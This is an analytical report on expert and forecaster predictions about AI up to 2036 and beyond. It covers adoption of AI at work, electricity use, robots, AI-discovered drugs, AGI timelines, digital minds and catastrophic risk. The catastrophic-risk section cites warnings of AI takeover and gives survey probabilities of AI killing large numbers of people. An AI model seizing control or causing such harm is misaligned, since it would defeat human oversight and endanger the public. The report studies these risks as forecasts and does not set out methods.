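If they are right, better evidence about AI capability will not bring economists much closer to agreement. The test assumes that everyone pictured the same thing when they read the rapid scenario. If one economist imagined a good office assistant and another imagined a replacement for the whole office, they would appear to disagree about economics when they disagreed about AI. The sample is also a small part of the profession, since only about 3% of the experts Karger's team invited completed the survey,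 which took around eight hours.

### Work, electricity, companionship and cybercrime

LEAP's experts expected faster adoption by 2030 than the economists in Karger's survey did, although the same institute helped run both surveys. The table gives medians. The LEAP figures come from Murphy and colleagues.

| Measure in the US | Starting level | LEAP experts, 2030 | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2030 if rapid |
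|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% | 10.1% | 24.2% |
| Electricity used by AI | 1% | 7% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship daily | 6% | 15% | | |
| Ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | | 20% | | |

The public expected 10% of working hours, and 12% of ride-hailing trips according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who summarised the LEAP results on his blog.

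For working hours, the higher forecast looks better so far. If the AI-assisted share keeps gaining as many points a year as it did between November 2024 and August 2025, it will reach about 17% by the end of 2030, close to the LEAP experts' 18%. Adoption would have to slow considerably to match the economists' 10.1%. However, 4.1% is the midpoint of an estimate that runs from 1.6% to 6.6%, so the early trend could be partly noise. An hour may also count as assisted even if the worker only asked a chatbot one question, so a high share would not prove that workers got much more done.

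The electricity forecasts will be harder to settle. Data centres run many programs besides AI, and few companies publish how much of their electricity goes to AI, so even the 1% for 2024 is an estimate. To reach 7% in 2030, AI's share would have to grow by about 38% a year. LEAP's experts expected that growth to slow sharply afterwards, with the share reaching 12% in 2040.

The median expert answering the LEAP question expected 30% of adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2040. The question defines companionship to include emotional support, social interaction and simulated relationships, so someone who talks through their problems with a chatbot every evening would count even if they don't think of it as a companion. The figure relies on self-reports, so embarrassment could keep it low for years and then stop mattering once the habit is common.

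Cybercrime is one of the few subjects with a forecast for 2031 itself. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $85 billion in 2031, so even the forecast for rapid progress is below the recent trend. The experts may expect banks and companies to defend themselves better, but the forecast also fits their tendency to expect fast trends to slow down.

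### Robots

Robots will probably spread more slowly than AI software because they cost too much. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that existing robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are as cheap as people for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. If the share grows at a constant percentage rate over that time, it will be about 0.7% in 2036.

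Current commercial uses of robots fit this estimate. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* finds that robots that mainly need to navigate are in commercial use, delivering food and moving goods in warehouses. Most industrial and household tasks are still beyond commercial robots. A World Economic Forum report, described in Zee News' *Next 5 years will shape robotics future*, gives two most likely outcomes for 2031. In one, robotics grows steadily in places like ports and mines. In the other, robots disappoint investors and funding shrinks.

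Investment banks are more optimistic. Goldman Sachs has tripled its forecast for humanoid robots in 2030 and expects manufacturers to have produced about 6.5 million by 2035, according to Darth Sahara (2026), *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году*. That would be a large industry, but the robots would still be few compared with human workers. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a page of employment forecasts, one professional forecaster points out that eliminating seven million jobs in that category would take a lot of robots. Goldman's worldwide total is less than one robot per job, although a robot can work more than one shift.

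Anthropic's figure of 40 years could be far too long if mass production, or AI that helps design the machines, makes prices fall faster than before. Experts have also expected more from household robots. For *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked specialists what share of the time people spend on housework could be automated within ten years. The average answer was 39%. Japanese men were notably pessimistic, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues link to how unequally Japanese couples divide housework. The specialists' home lives may have influenced their answers as much as their knowledge of robotics did.

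The cost problem also makes Karger's rapid scenario hard to judge. By the end of 2030, AI might match its description of programming and research while robots still match the slow scenario. A panel would then have to decide whether to give more weight to programming and research or to robots.

### Drugs designed with AI

LEAP asked what share of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. A quarter of the experts expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

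Few drugs discovered with AI can reach patients by 2031, however good the AI is. A new drug usually takes about ten years from discovery to approval, and most of that time is spent testing it in people. A drug that enters Phase 3, the last and largest stage of trials, in 2026 might be approved around 2030 if all goes well. For the same reason, many of the drugs that will count in 2040 have to be discovered by the early 2030s. The optimists can be right only if AI becomes standard in drug discovery within a few years and its candidates succeed in trials at least as often as others do.

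Some of the disagreement may be over what counts as discovering a drug with AI. By 2040 nearly every drug company will probably use AI at some point in its research, so a majority is easy to reach if any use counts. It is much harder to reach if the AI has to have chosen the target or designed the molecule.

### Institutions and the pace of change

The strongest general objection to fast forecasts for 2031 is that people and organisations will set the pace of social change more than AI's capabilities will. Clinical trials are a good example. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November. They reject what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies.

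*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not mean they think AI is unimportant. They also accept that institutions can change. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) takes up their medical example. AI may find drugs faster while trials still take years, which raises the question of whether regulators could redesign the trials.

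This argument explains a lot of what has happened, including the steady demand for radiologists and the slow spread of self-driving cars. Karger's economists gave much the same reason for expecting ordinary growth. It applies less well to AI research, where a company can run an experiment the same day without permission from a regulator, a hospital or a customer. A new company can also organise itself around AI from the start and take business from older ones that are slow to change. Capability could therefore advance quickly inside AI companies while most of the economy changes gradually, in which case Kapoor and colleagues would be partly right, and so would the insiders.

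Kapoor and colleagues give no dates or probabilities, but Karger's survey offers a way to test their view. If a panel decides in 2030 that AI progress was rapid, and growth stays below about 3% over the next few years, institutions will look like the main limit. Growth above 5% would be strong evidence against their view.

### About 2036: general human-level AI

Experts and insiders disagree most about when AI will match people at nearly all mental work. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

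These dates apply only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An expert with the median answers therefore gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039, a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and a 50% chance by about 2057. Headlines that give 2050 as the experts' date for AGI overstate their confidence.

| Source | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 |
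| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | 50% by December 2030 |
| Lifland, January 2026 | 50% by January 2035 |
| ESPAI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |

Each source uses its own definition, and LEAP's date also includes the time the panel takes to agree. But definitions are very unlikely to explain the whole difference between 75% by 2036 and 20% by 2039.

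The panel's record suggests moving its dates earlier. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and AI solved two in 2026. Their date for eight-hour software tasks also seems to have been years too late. But a computer can check both of those kinds of task, whereas LEAP's definition of AGI covers every office occupation, including those of negotiators, therapists and managers. Falling short in one occupation is enough to delay AGI under this definition, so an AI that could do 95% of office jobs would not qualify, even though it would change the economy enormously.

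#### Ratings of AI's impact by 2040

Experts who put AGI decades away still expect AI to matter a great deal before then. On Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, LEAP's experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at the level of electricity by 2040, a 24% chance of being at the level of agriculture, and an 11% chance of being comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, and the public expected AI to be less important.

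Experts' average rating has risen since summer 2025, mostly because people who had expected less moved up to the level of electricity. The share who considered that level the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, while experts' average probability for the two levels above it rose only from 32% to 35%. Among individual panelists, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Nine months of rapid progress in mathematics and programming persuaded many experts that AI will be at least as important as electricity, but few that it will be the most important technology in history.

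### Digital minds

Some researchers expect digital minds (computers with subjective experience) within about ten years. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey gave digital minds a 20% chance of existing by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. Participants gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that anyone will ever create one.

Specialists and the public seem to agree here, which is rare. Another 2025 survey, by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, found the same median date of 2050 among AI researchers and American adults. Its sample of researchers was larger and more representative than Caviola and Saad's.

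Participants assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system created by 2040. They estimated that, within five years of its creation, digital minds could together have as much capacity for wellbeing and suffering as a billion people. Software is easy to copy, so the number of digital minds could grow as fast as companies add computers.

There is no accepted test for whether a computer feels anything, so this forecast may never resolve. Forecasters could instead predict what people will believe and do by 2036, for example whether most Americans will say in a survey that some AI systems have feelings, or whether any country will have passed a law against mistreating them. Caviola and Saad's participants expected moderate public support for basic protections within a decade of the first digital mind, but little support for full civil rights.

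### Catastrophic harm

LEAP's ninth wave, run in May and June 2026, covered two sizes of disaster. The smaller is an AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, who are outsiders with good forecasting records, gave it 70%, and the public gave it 35%.

Both professional groups thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is an even chance it happens by 2035. That implies a chance of about 31% by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from mistakes by AI in critical infrastructure. Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a technology that may soon help to run power grids and weapons, but it can be hard to tell whether AI caused an accident. If a plant explodes because an operator followed bad advice from an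 AI, investigators may blame the operator.

The larger disaster is one in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If it is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers are far lower than Christiano's warning of a "high" risk of takeover within three years suggests, though an AI could take over without killing anyone. Panelists who gave higher estimates argued that rapid progress leaves governments less time to adapt. Others expected smaller accidents to lead to strict rules before anything on this scale could happen. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but the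 suspension did not count because the models were already public.

We cannot judge from past forecasts how much to trust a probability like 5% for an event that has never happened. The difference between the rows is more informative than either row alone, because the same people answered both questions and most of them thought faster progress means more danger.

### How events in 2028 would change forecasts for 2036

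Some of the disagreement about 2036 depends on questions that will be settled by the end of 2028, such as whether AI will be doing most AI research by then. Suppose the median LEAP date for AGI would be right if progress continued at today's pace. AGI would then be 24 years away at the end of 2026 and 22 years away at the end of 2028. If automated research sped up progress from that point, AGI would arrive much sooner.

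| Pace of progress after 2028 | Date of AGI |
|---|---|
| Same as today | End of 2050 |
| Twice as fast | End of 2039 |
| Three times as fast | Spring 2036 |

An expert who now says 2050 could therefore accept a date close to Lifland's if she saw research speed up threefold, without changing her mind about how difficult AGI is. The calculation exaggerates the effect if her 2050 forecast already allows for some speed-up, or if the last part of the work depends on real-world experience that AI can't gather any faster.

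Another question is whether companies will be keeping their strongest models for themselves at the end of 2028. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI will assist with at least 40% of American working hours in 2036. She gives this a 60% chance if companies sell their best models and 35% if they don't, and thinks there is a 30% chance that they won't. Her forecast today is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 35% ≈ 53%.

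If she learns at the end of 2028 that the best models are still internal, she should lower this forecast to 35%. But she might raise her forecast for AGI, because a company that stops selling its best model has more computing power left for research.
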